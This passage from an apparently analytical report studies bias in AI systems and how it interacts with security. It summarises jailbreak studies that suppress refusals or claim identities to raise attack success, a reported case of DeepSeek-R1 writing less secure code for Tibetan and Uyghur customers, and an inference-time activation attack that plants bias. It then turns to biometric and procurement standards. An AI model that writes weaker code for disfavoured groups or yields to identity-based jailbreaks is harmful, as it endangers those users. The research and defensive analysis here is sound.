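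A stronger objection is that a jailbreak seems to add biases of its own. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) ran one automated jailbreak method twice, and the two resulting attacks produced different patterns of group preference in the same models. If the attacks had uncovered an existing bias, the patterns should have been similar.

Himelstein and colleagues suppressed refusal inside ten open models. A model turns its input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers called activations, and they identified and removed a pattern in these numbers that accompanies refusal. They then asked 4,800 questions, each of which required the model to say which of ten groups best fitted a flattering, derogatory or neutral description. Qwen (14 billion parameters) went from answering 13% of the questions to answering 94%, and Llama 2 (7 billion) from 20% to 100%. The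 answers were far from evenly spread across the groups. When asked which nationality would make a strong job candidate, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) chose "American" about 91% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from an even split.

Himelstein and colleagues argue that their method adds no bias of its own, partly because scores on BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes, hardly changed when they applied it. But the refusal rate on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell only from 73% to 69%, so this check can't establish much. The model is also forced to choose, and if it always gives its most likely answer, it will name the same group every time, even if that group is only slightly more probable than the other nine. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how strong the preference is, or show that the model would favour American applicants when reading their CVs.

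### A hiring test without an attack

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models pairs of CVs that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as the candidate's name, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the test, the four open models had racial gaps in interview offers of less than about two percentage points, as earlier studies would predict.

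The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. When the details were about Meta, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three leading commercial models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gaps in the main results were 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

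Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Reading the reasoning did not help detect the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

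The hiring test results are better evidence about ordinary use than jailbreak output is, although the test left out detailed job descriptions and compared only two races and two genders. The results also make it harder to treat jailbreak output as a model's "true" bias. The attacks in CoBia drew out hostile claims about many groups, including racial minorities, while the hiring test found gaps in favour of Black candidates. An employer who relied on the jailbreak results could therefore correct in the wrong direction.

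The hiring gap is exploitable in the same way as the lender's weaker check on one group. Models favoured CVs that mentioned a historically Black college, even when nothing else indicated race. An applicant who knew this could invent such an affiliation to improve their chances.

### Unequal protection by identity

When a language model refuses to write abuse, it protects the people the abuse would target. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) measured whether this protection is equal across groups. They built 43,961 jailbreak prompts in English and Portuguese, designed to elicit hateful text about 16 minority groups, and ran them on 14 models. Within a single model, the defence rate (the share of prompts that failed to produce hateful text) differed by up to 42% depending on the group targeted.

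The next table shows how far the defence rate for seven targets was above or below the average, in percentage points.

| Target | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jews | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| Disabled people | −8.1 | −4.1 |

The order is similar in both languages, which suggests the differences don't come from particular English words. Brito and colleagues think models have learned to recognize abuse of groups prominent in American public debate, without learning a general idea of hateful content. They note that models defended Mexicans well but Chinese people poorly, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia.

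Brito and colleagues applied the same attack strategies to every group, but the prompts were not perfectly matched. They built each group's prompts from existing hate speech about that group, and some of this material may be easier to recognize as hateful. They also didn't test harmless prompts, so a model that refused every request mentioning Black people would get a perfect defence rate for that group, even though it would also refuse ordinary questions about Black history.

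They also report that larger models have wider gaps. In the Qwen 3 family, the average defence rate rose from 2% in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 16% in one with 32 billion, and the standard deviation between groups rose from 0.4 points to 6.2. The larger model defended Black people 31% of the time and people with physical disabilities 8% of the time. The smaller model's average and spread are so low that it can't have defended any group much more than 3% of the time. The larger model therefore treats groups less equally but defends both of these groups more often, as with the image classifiers whose gaps widened while their worst class improved.

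At such low defence rates, the inequality also makes little practical difference to an attacker. If attempts are independent, someone trying to get abusive text from the larger Qwen model needs an average of 1.4 attempts when the target is Black people and 1.1 when it is people with physical disabilities. The model's poor protection of every group is the more urgent problem. Unequal protection would matter more in a model that stopped 99% of attacks on one group and 90% on another, because an attacker would need about 100 attempts for the first group and 10 for the second.

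Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, varied the identity of the person making the request rather than that of the target. They sent each model harmful requests that differed only in whether the user claimed to belong to a marginalized or a privileged group, using identity words the model had supplied. In all nine models in their main comparison, the requests succeeded more often when the user claimed a marginalized identity.

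| Model | No identity given | Marginalized identity | Privileged identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 54.7% | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.0% | 33.7% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2 | 24.0% | 28.1% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 3.0% |

An attacker can claim any identity, so anyone can exploit this bias, but the gain is modest. On GPT-4o, claiming a marginalized identity raised the success rate by 8.7 percentage points over claiming none. The bias also adds little to a much stronger existing attack. When Lee and Seong added identity words to that attack, its success rose from 98 to 100 of 100 prompts on Llama 2 and from 95 to 99 on Phi, a small Microsoft model.

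Lee and Seong blame biases that safety training introduces, but they concede that the biases could also come from earlier training or from system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Running the test on the same model before and after safety training would help settle whether safety training is the source.

### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

Language models also write software, and bias in how they write it can create security flaws even when nobody attacks the model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a possible case in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The suspected cause is political bias, but the result would also be unfair to some groups, because Tibetan and Uyghur customers would get less secure code than others.

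CrowdStrike, an American security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, which was irrelevant to the task. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, producing 30,250 responses. A second language model scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of its judgments on whether code was vulnerable and found 91% of them correct.

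CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code when the prompts had no politically sensitive terms. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 43%, or about eight percentage points, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so an external filter can't have caused the refusals.

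In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. Every version had severe flaws, and the one they describe in detail left its administration page open to anyone. Websites for a football fan club had flaws too, but much less serious ones.

The main result is less certain than its sample size suggests. Each description received 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 responses, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, which would just pass the usual test of significance. But with 120 descriptions, about six would pass that test by chance. The responses are also not fully independent, because they repeat the same 50 tasks. The refusals are harder to attribute to chance because they were so frequent.

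CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", might have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and that this association might then affect unrelated work. Researchers have observed a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. The CrowdStrike study, which compares finished models rather than stages of training, didn't test this explanation for DeepSeek-R1.

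*gersonkroiz's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed attempt to replicate the finding. gersonkroiz and a collaborator tried two of the sensitive terms and a control on 20 tasks, with five runs of each, and found no noticeable difference between prompts with and without the terms. They also found none when they tried simpler yes-or-no judgements of whether the code had a particular flaw.

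This is weak evidence against the original finding. With 100 responses per condition, a real increase from 19% to 27% would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The replication also found vulnerable code in 85% of the control responses in one experiment, which leaves little room for an increase. A commenter who read some of these responses agreed that the code was insecure, so the tasks may have been harder than CrowdStrike's or the standard stricter. gersonkroiz adds that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no security background.

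If the effect is real, ordinary tests for political bias would miss it. For example, a government purchasing rule that required politically neutral answers would not catch a program that expresses no opinion but stores passwords badly. CrowdStrike recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used, and the hiring study supports the same approach.

### Planting a bias without changing the model

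The biases described so far came from training. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) shows that an attacker can also add bias while a model is answering, without changing its weights (the parameters learned in training) or the user's prompt. The paper studies diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, revising their predictions for each blank until they commit to one. The attacker controls part of the software that runs the model. At each step, the attack measures how likely the model is to give the answer the attacker wants and uses this to adjust the model's activations (the values it computes internally).

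The main test used 400 BBQ questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, such as which of two people was unqualified for a job when nothing indicated that either was. The correct answer is that one can't tell. Hashmi and colleagues asked each question with the options in three different orders. The results below are for an attack that tried to make LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, name the Black person.

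| Answer | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black person | 12.8% | 30.4% |
| Other person | 11.0% | 13.8% |
| Can't tell | 76.3% | 48.1% |
| Invalid | 0.0% | 7.8% |

The gap between the first two rows rose from 1.8 to 16.7 points (the rates are rounded). Existing methods that push the model with a fixed strength produced gaps of at most 4.6 points. A fixed push is too weak to change some answers and strong enough to garble others, whereas the attack can adjust to each question. The attack took about 40 minutes to prepare and run on one graphics processor.

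The attack's success varied by target group and model. It raised the gap against old people by 37 points and against Arabs by 22, but attacks aimed at Asian, Latino and white people produced too many invalid answers to count as successes. On a second diffusion model, Dream, the gap rose by only 4 points, and on a third, a fixed push worked slightly better. The results also depended heavily on the order of the options. LLaDA's gap was 39.5 points when the attacker's preferred answer came first and averaged 5.3 points otherwise. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show whether the attack could slant longer text.

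An attacker with this much access could simply replace the model's answers, but changing its activations is harder to trace. The poisoned lending models carried their bias in their parameters, so an auditor with a copy of the model could measure it. Here, testing a copy would not reveal the attack, because the copy is the same model that the provider trained. Hashmi and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the service that people use, where the attack can be detected because it leads to fewer "can't tell" answers and more invalid ones.

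### What does debiasing do to resistance against attack?

There is little evidence on this question, and much of it concerns old models. Lee and Seong measured the interaction directly in three small open models, Llama 2, Phi and Qwen 2, all released by 2024. They sent each model harmful requests, then repeated the requests with a short added instruction to treat groups fairly. The table gives the success rate of the requests before and after the instruction was added.

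| Model | Marginalized identity | Privileged identity | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 28.1% → 17.1% | 19.3% → 14.3% | 23.7% → 15.7% |
| Phi | 43.9% → 42.1% | 38.3% → 40.8% | 41.1% → 41.4% |
| Qwen 2 | 19.7% → 17.5% | 16.7% → 19.0% | 18.2% → 18.3% |

The gap between identities narrowed in all three models, although in Qwen 2 it also reversed. Lee and Seong conclude that the models became safer overall, but the average success rate fell only for Llama 2. In the other two, the instruction mostly moved risk from one identity to the other.

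As with the face check, the higher of the two rates matters more for security than the average. The higher rate fell by 11 points for Llama 2 but by less than 2 for Phi and Qwen 2. Even the improvement in Llama 2 may have little to do with fairness. Another defensive instruction, from earlier work on jailbreaks, lowered the two rates to 20.6% and 14.9%, so any well-worded reminder to be careful might provide much of the benefit.

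Karvonen and Marks developed a more thorough kind of debiasing that changes the model's activations. For each layer, they find the direction u in which the average activations for two groups differ, such as those for Black and white candidates, and the midpoint b between the two averages along that direction. They then replace every activation v with

v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If the two groups' averages are at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.7 moves to 2 while staying the same in every other direction. Applying this for race and gender removes the simplest trace of either from what later layers receive.

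In the open models tested, this reduced the hiring gaps to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It worked on real CVs even though the directions were found using synthetic text, and it also reduced the bias from college affiliations. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The main experiments did not test whether the debiased models were easier to jailbreak.

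Hiding race from a model could help or hurt its security. If the model relies on recognizing a group to refuse abuse about it, as Brito and colleagues' results suggest, hiding race could weaken the refusals that protect Black people. It could also stop a user's claimed identity from influencing whether the model complies. Running both kinds of jailbreak test before and after the change would show which effect is larger. The method also adds a risk because it relies on software that can alter activations while the model runs. Hashmi and colleagues' attacker uses the same kind of access to plant a bias, so an operator who debiases a model this way has to protect that software as carefully as the model itself.

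### What does safety training do to bias?

Training a model to refuse more attacks can also protect groups that the training never mentioned. Brito and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to prefer refusals over hateful text it had written. They left out every example about Native Americans, yet the defence rate for that group rose from 32% to 73%. When they instead left out the most effective type of attack, the defence rate against it rose from 6% to 39%. This suggests that a model can learn a general rule against abuse if its training covers enough groups.

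Brito and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for excessive refusals or for damage to the model's other abilities, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. A model with a higher defence rate may also still be biased. Himelstein and colleagues found strong group preferences in models whose safety training made them refuse most of the questions. The commercial models in the hiring study had safety training too. A model that refuses to rank nationalities can still rank applicants unequally, because an employer's request to screen a CV gives it no obvious reason to refuse.

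## How is a low-bias requirement written?

An employer worried about the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured might require in its next contract that the software "shall be unbiased". The supplier could then show that the software is equally accurate for Black and white applicants, and the employer could show that the software offers them interviews at different rates. The contract would not settle whether the software meets the requirement.

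A bias requirement is testable if two competent laboratories examining the same system would reach the same verdict, apart from sampling error. Such a requirement must specify seven things.

| Part | What it settles | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Whose results the tester compares | The supplier compares men with women and misses a gap by skin tone |
| Measure | Which rate counts | A lender meets equalized odds and fails demographic parity |
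| Limit | How high the rate, or how wide the gap, may be | The supplier can call any gap small |
| Population | Whom the test subjects represent | A test on office workers hides failures among pensioners |
| Statistical confidence | How sure the result has to be | A lucky result in a small test counts as a pass |
| Operating conditions | The devices, changes and attacks under which the limit applies | The system passes in good light and fails in dim light |
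| Breach | What each side does if the system fails | The supplier has no reason to fix it |

### Setting the limit

A limit can be absolute, with the same maximum error rate for every group, or relative, with a maximum difference between groups. Suppose one face login system has a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 for men and 1 in 50,000 for women, and another has a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both. A strict relative limit rejects the first system and accepts the second, although the false match rate for women is five times lower with the first. An absolute limit of 1 in 10,000 accepts both. For security, the absolute limit is the better starting point, because an impostor's chance of getting into an account depends on the rate for the account owner's group, not on the rates for other groups. A requirement can add a relative limit where unequal treatment is itself the harm.

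The requirement also needs a rule for which party has the burden of proof when a test is inconclusive. Suppose the limit on wrongful rejections is 5%, and a laboratory observes 100 independent login attempts by genuine customers from one group. If the supplier has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the system passes only with zero or one rejection. If the buyer has to show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, the system fails only with ten or more. With two to nine rejections, the system therefore fails under the first rule and passes under the second.

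### Rewriting "unbiased" for a face login

For a bank's face login, "the system shall be unbiased" could become the following. Most of the numerical limits come from published standards, and the other details are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Groups | The limits apply separately to women and men, to ages 18–30, 31–50 and over 50, to three ranges of skin tone, and to each combination of sex and skin tone. |
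| Measures | For each group, the laboratory reports the false match rate between its members, the false non-match rate, and the share of spoofs the system accepts. A customer whom the system cannot enrol counts as a false non-match. |
| Limits | In every group, false matches stay below 1 in 10,000, false non-matches below 5%, and accepted spoofs below 7% for each type of spoof. |
| Population | The test subjects represent the bank's adult customers within each group and use the phones those customers own. |
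| Confidence | The supplier shows with 95% confidence that each rate is below its limit. |
| Conditions | One threshold applies to everyone. The limits hold in daylight, indoor light and dim light, with stored pictures up to three years old, and against printed photographs, videos and masks. The laboratory repeats the test every year and before any change to the model or threshold. |
| Breach | The bank requires a PIN from all customers within two days. The supplier fixes the fault at its own cost and passes a new test within 60 days, or the bank may end the contract and recover its fees. |

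The phrase "between its members" matters because comparisons across groups can lower the measured false match rate. If a laboratory pairs people at random from equal numbers of men and women, about half of its comparisons are between a man and a woman. If the system almost never matches a man to a woman, the measured rate is about half the rate for an impostor of the customer's own sex. A reported rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean about 1 in 5,000 for such an impostor.

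Counting failed enrolments includes people whose faces the software cannot detect. They never reach the login stage, so an ordinary false non-match rate leaves them out. The PIN applies to all customers because asking only one group for it would mean unequal service because of a technical fault.

### Limits in biometric standards

NIST, the US standards institute, publishes its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) in several volumes, including one on logging in and one on identity proofing, the check that new users are who they claim to be. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, runs a certification programme for software that compares a selfie with the picture on an identity document. The programme's limits are in the Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

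| | NIST, login | NIST, identity proofing | FIDO, face verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches, overall | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 at level 1, 1 in 3,000 at level 2 |
| False matches, by group | 1 in 10,000 | At most 25% worse than overall | No limit |
| Wrongful rejections, overall | 5%, recommended | 1% | 7%, or 5% at level 2 with a digital picture from the document |
| Wrongful rejections, by group | No limit | At most 25% worse than overall | 6%, in an optional test |
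| Accepted spoofs, overall | 7%, recommended | 7% | 7% for each type, 4% across all types |
| Accepted spoofs, by group | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The columns are not perfectly comparable because FIDO counts whole login transactions, each of which may include several attempts. At level 1, the vendor must also submit its own data to support a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better.

NIST's login rule is the closest to the bank's requirement. It sets an absolute limit on false matches for every demographic group, including groups defined by sex and skin tone where these affect performance. It also requires one fixed threshold, because NIST considers changing it for each group infeasible. This rules out the laboratory's earlier option of raising the threshold only for employees with a higher false match rate. Other safeguards limit the damage when the face check fails. A face can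 only be used together with a physical device, such as a phone, and users must always have an alternative that does not rely on biometrics.

For identity proofing, NIST limits each group's error rates relative to the overall rates. If the overall false non-match rate is 0.6%, no group's rate may exceed 0.75%, and if the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's may exceed 1 in 8,000. The groups are defined by sex, age and skin tone, where these affect performance.

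This rule is looser than it looks for large groups, because a group's own errors raise the overall rate. If a group makes up a share s of the comparisons, the highest ratio the rule allows between its error rate and everyone else's is

1.25 · (1 − s) / (1 − 1.25 · s)

For a group that makes up a tenth of the comparisons, the ratio is 1.29. For a group that makes up half, such as women, it is 1.67, so women's error rate could be 67% higher than men's. A limit relative to the overall rate therefore depends on the mix of people in the test, and a supplier can change the result by changing the mix. Comparing the groups with each other would avoid this.

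NIST also requires independent laboratories to test the software periodically, including its performance for each group. The provider must assess the software in conditions close to actual use, with the devices people are likely to have, and publish at least a summary of the results. These rules specify most of the seven parts. However, the 25% limit applies to measured rates, and the rule itself does not set how sure the tester must be that a group's true rate is within the limit.

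NIST leaves the testing method largely to an international standard, ISO's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), whose part 10 deals with differences between demographic groups. Part 10 covers failures to enrol, failures to capture a usable picture, recognition errors and shifts in similarity scores. It also defines an overall measure of how equally a system performs, according to Biometric Update's *International standard for biometric bias measurement unanimously approved*. The standard sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences, so a buyer who asks only for a test under it will get a report but must still decide what counts as a pass. A contract should name the edition, since DIN's *Biometric performance testing and reporting*, a German project listing, shows a revision starting in January 2025.

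### What FIDO's 6% limit covers

FIDO compares each group with a fixed benchmark, which is one of the ISO standard's options. A system passes FIDO's optional bias test if it rejects fewer than 6% of genuine users in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin tone groups. The test needs at least 245 subjects, who report their own age, gender and skin tone. Subjects can give their gender as "other", but the laboratory does not analyse that group because it is too small.

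Wrongful rejections can do serious harm. The FIDO Alliance's *Bias in Biometrics* mentions Uber drivers in Britain who took legal action in 2021, claiming that the company had ended their contracts because its software could not recognize them. But the test does not cover false matches, so a system could pass even if its false match rate were ten times higher for one group than for the others, as in the earlier example of the badge thieves.

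The group test also favors the vendor when the result is uncertain. For its overall limits, FIDO requires the upper end of an 80% confidence interval to be below the limit, so the vendor has to show that the system is good enough. But it chose the 6% group benchmark to keep the chance of wrongly flagging a group below 5%. This is reasonable for groups of as few as 50 people, which can easily differ by chance, but a group whose true rate is somewhat above 6% may pass.

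When the system fails to enrol someone, FIDO laboratories also replace that person with another test subject. A group's wrongful rejection rate therefore excludes the people for whom the system works worst, whereas the bank's requirement would include them.

### General standards and the EU AI Act

General AI standards are less specific about numbers. ISO/IEC TR 24027, from 2021, describes ways to measure bias at every stage of a system's life. The aim stated in its scope is to deal with "bias-related vulnerabilities", which sounds like security language, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers techniques for reducing unwanted bias in models that classify cases or predict numbers. Both can help a supplier meet a limit, but the buyer still has to choose that limit.

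The BSI published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for auditing AI cloud services, four years before its white paper on bias. It has one set of criteria for bias and another for security and robustness. An auditor who applies them separately could find that a service resists attacks on average and has small gaps on ordinary data, without learning whether the gaps stay small during an attack.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its Articles 10 and 15 are the most directly relevant to bias and security in high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover the lender in earlier examples. The bank's face login probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

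Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to examine its datasets for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system. This requirement addresses distribution shift as well as fairness, since it would count against a lender that trained its model in one country and used it unchanged in another.

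Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a lender wrongly refuses most applicants from one district, it collects few repayment records there. If its model learns only from the lender's own loans, there is little data to correct the mistake.

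The same article requires protection, where appropriate, against poisoning, adversarial examples and other attacks that alter a system's outputs or performance. This requirement doesn't mention gaps between groups, but the duty to prevent poisoning should cover attacks on fairness too, because a data broker who poisons a lender's model so that it rejects applicants from one district has altered the model's outputs. The Act sets no numerical limit in either article on how large a gap may be, before or after an attack.

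The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One reason was that the supporting European standards were late. Contracts should therefore take their dates from the current text of the Act, not the 2024 version.

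A provider that follows one of these standards is legally presumed to comply once the Commission has published a reference to it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC cover bias in one draft, prEN 18283, and cybersecurity in another, prEN 18282. As with AIC4, a provider could satisfy each without testing how bias and cybersecurity interact.

### "Unbiased AI" in American government purchasing

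In US federal purchasing, "unbiased" now mainly has a political sense. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) implements the order by requiring agencies to include two principles in new contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models do not slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

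The memo is dated 11 December 2025 and expires two years later unless the office extends it. It does not apply to national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, an agency must request the model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. If a vendor refuses to correct a breach, the agency can terminate the contract.

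The memo is therefore fairly clear about documents and breaches, but it sets no numerical limit and names no groups. Parts of it can still be tested. The memo mentions prompt pairs, two requests that differ only in their political content. A buyer could require that, across 500 pairs differing only in the party they concern, the model's refusal rates for the two parties differ by no more than three percentage points, with 95% confidence. For truth-seeking, a tester could measure accuracy on questions with well-established answers and check whether the model expresses uncertainty when the evidence conflicts.

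Other parts of the requirement are hard to test. A slanted answer doesn't show whether the developer intended the slant, although system prompts and training records might. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one party's claim about a statistic is true and the other's is false, a truthful model has to answer the two prompts differently, and the memo doesn't say which principle takes priority. A tester would have to remove such pairs or judge them separately, and choosing them is politically contentious.

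The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) turns the memo into a contract clause. Its neutrality rule depends less on intent, since the system's default behaviour must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must also test for demographic bias, so the clause covers bias in the fairness sense too. The contractor must check compliance every year unless the government sets another schedule, and give advance notice of changes likely to affect neutrality, accuracy or safety.

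If the contractor breaches the clause, the department sends a written notice, and the contractor must carry out a corrective plan within a set period at no extra cost. If the contractor fails to do so, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or pursue termination.

However, the clause does not specify how much bias would trigger any of this. The department tells its purchasing officers to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but to require only testing and a mitigation plan for bias. The clause is also unclear about who writes the tests, because it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor that writes its own test can choose prompts on which its model does well.

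The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, has drafted its own clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes a June draft that required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revised clause, including its "unbiased AI principles". The agency then issued a version ahead of formal rulemaking, effective 19 October, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

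A political neutrality test should not replace a fairness or security test. The Office of Management and Budget suggests that neutrality will probably matter less than truth-seeking for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. That seems right for the summaries. But a coding tool that gives politically neutral answers could still write insecure code of the kind CrowdStrike reported, so its buyer needs a separate security test.

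### Does fairness have to survive attack or shift?

Several of these texts deal with changed conditions, but none sets a numerical limit on the gap between groups during a deliberate attack.

| Text | Bias when conditions change | Bias under attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, login | No separate rule | Group limit on false matches, but only for impostors who make no effort |
| NIST, identity proofing | Group assessment in realistic conditions, with periodic independent tests | Attack detection tested by group, with no group limit |
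| FIDO, face verification | No separate rule for groups | Spoof limits for all users together |
| EU AI Act | Data suited to the setting, and control of feedback loops | General protection against attacks |
| Office of Management and Budget | Agencies may ask about continuing tests | Agencies may ask about tests that try to provoke biased answers |
| Department of Energy | Regular checks, and notice of changes | The department may ask about adversarial testing |

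The false match rate covers impostors who simply present their own face, and NIST acknowledges that it does not account for active impersonation. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If the attacker instead holds up photographs and the system accepts 7% of them, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 52% of the time. NIST allows a system with spoof detection ten consecutive failures before it must impose a delay. The attacker would still need the customer's phone or other device. Because the group limit on false matches covers only the much weaker attack, the bank's requirement also applies the 7% limit on spoofs to every group.

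A limit that has to hold under attack also needs a threat model. For spoofs, the requirement can specify the materials, the number of attempts and the time the laboratory has to prepare. For a chatbot, it can specify a set of jailbreak methods and the highest success rate allowed for abuse aimed at any one group. Testing against that limit would expose differences like those Brito and colleagues found.

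Some limits on bias are impossible to guarantee. A lender might want its demographic parity gap to stay below five percentage points even if an attacker corrupts up to 2% of its training records. If the minority makes up a tenth of the population, the lender cannot guarantee this, because Konstantinov and Lampert's worst case is a gap of at least 11 points. The lender would do better to require a cap on each source's share of every group's records, and a new test of the gap on independently collected data before it uses the model.

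## How is a low-bias requirement tested, and can the test be cheated?

The bank's supplier has to show that its face login wrongly accepts fewer than one stranger in 10,000 in every group. Showing that errors are this rare takes a very large test. A supplier that knows a test is under way can cheat by making the system behave better than it does for customers.

### How many people does a test need?

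If the false match rate is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 5% after about 30,000 comparisons. A laboratory that sees no false matches in 30,000 comparisons can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below a limit of 1 in 10,000, but it needs that many comparisons for each group.

A test that allows no errors can fail a system that meets the limit. For example, a system with a true false match rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, produces an average of 1.5 false matches in 30,000 comparisons, so it usually fails. A larger test can allow some errors and still give 95% confidence.

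| False matches allowed | Comparisons needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 76% |

For 30,000 fully independent comparisons, the laboratory would need 60,000 people from each group, with nobody in more than one pair. If it instead compares everyone with everyone else, the 245 subjects that FIDO requires as a minimum form 29,890 pairs. But these pairs overlap, and each subject appears in 244 of them. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the laboratory happened to recruit someone whose face the system confuses with many others, so the test gives less certainty than the number of pairs suggests.

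Gaps in common outcomes, such as loan approvals, take fewer people to measure. If the rates in two groups of n people are r₁ and r₂, the 95% margin of error for the gap is about

1.96 · √( (r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)) / n )

The margin of error is widest when both rates are 50%. A margin of five percentage points then requires about 770 people per group, compared with about 280 when both rates are 10%. A margin of one point requires 25 times as many people, or up to about 19,200 per group.

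If a group makes up 1% of the public, a random sample needs about 77,000 people to include 770 of its members. The laboratory can recruit members directly, but it then has to check that they are typical of the group. Testing overlapping groups requires even more people. Two sexes, three age bands and three ranges of skin tone form 18 combinations, which at 770 people each require about 13,900 people. More comparisons also make false alarms more likely. Even if no gaps exist, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 18 independent comparisons at 95% confidence will show one. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a stricter standard for each comparison and about 1,800 people per combination.

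It is therefore impractical for a buyer to measure every conceivable group precisely. It makes more sense to set limits for the groups most likely to be harmed and to search for other failures with fewer resources.

### Changing only the protected attribute

For models that work on records, such as loan applications, software can do the searching:

1. Generate a record, for example a 40-year-old man with an income of $45,000.
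2. Copy it and change only the protected attribute, here from man to woman.
3. Run the model on both records.
4. If the answers differ, save the pair as a failure and look for more failures among similar records.

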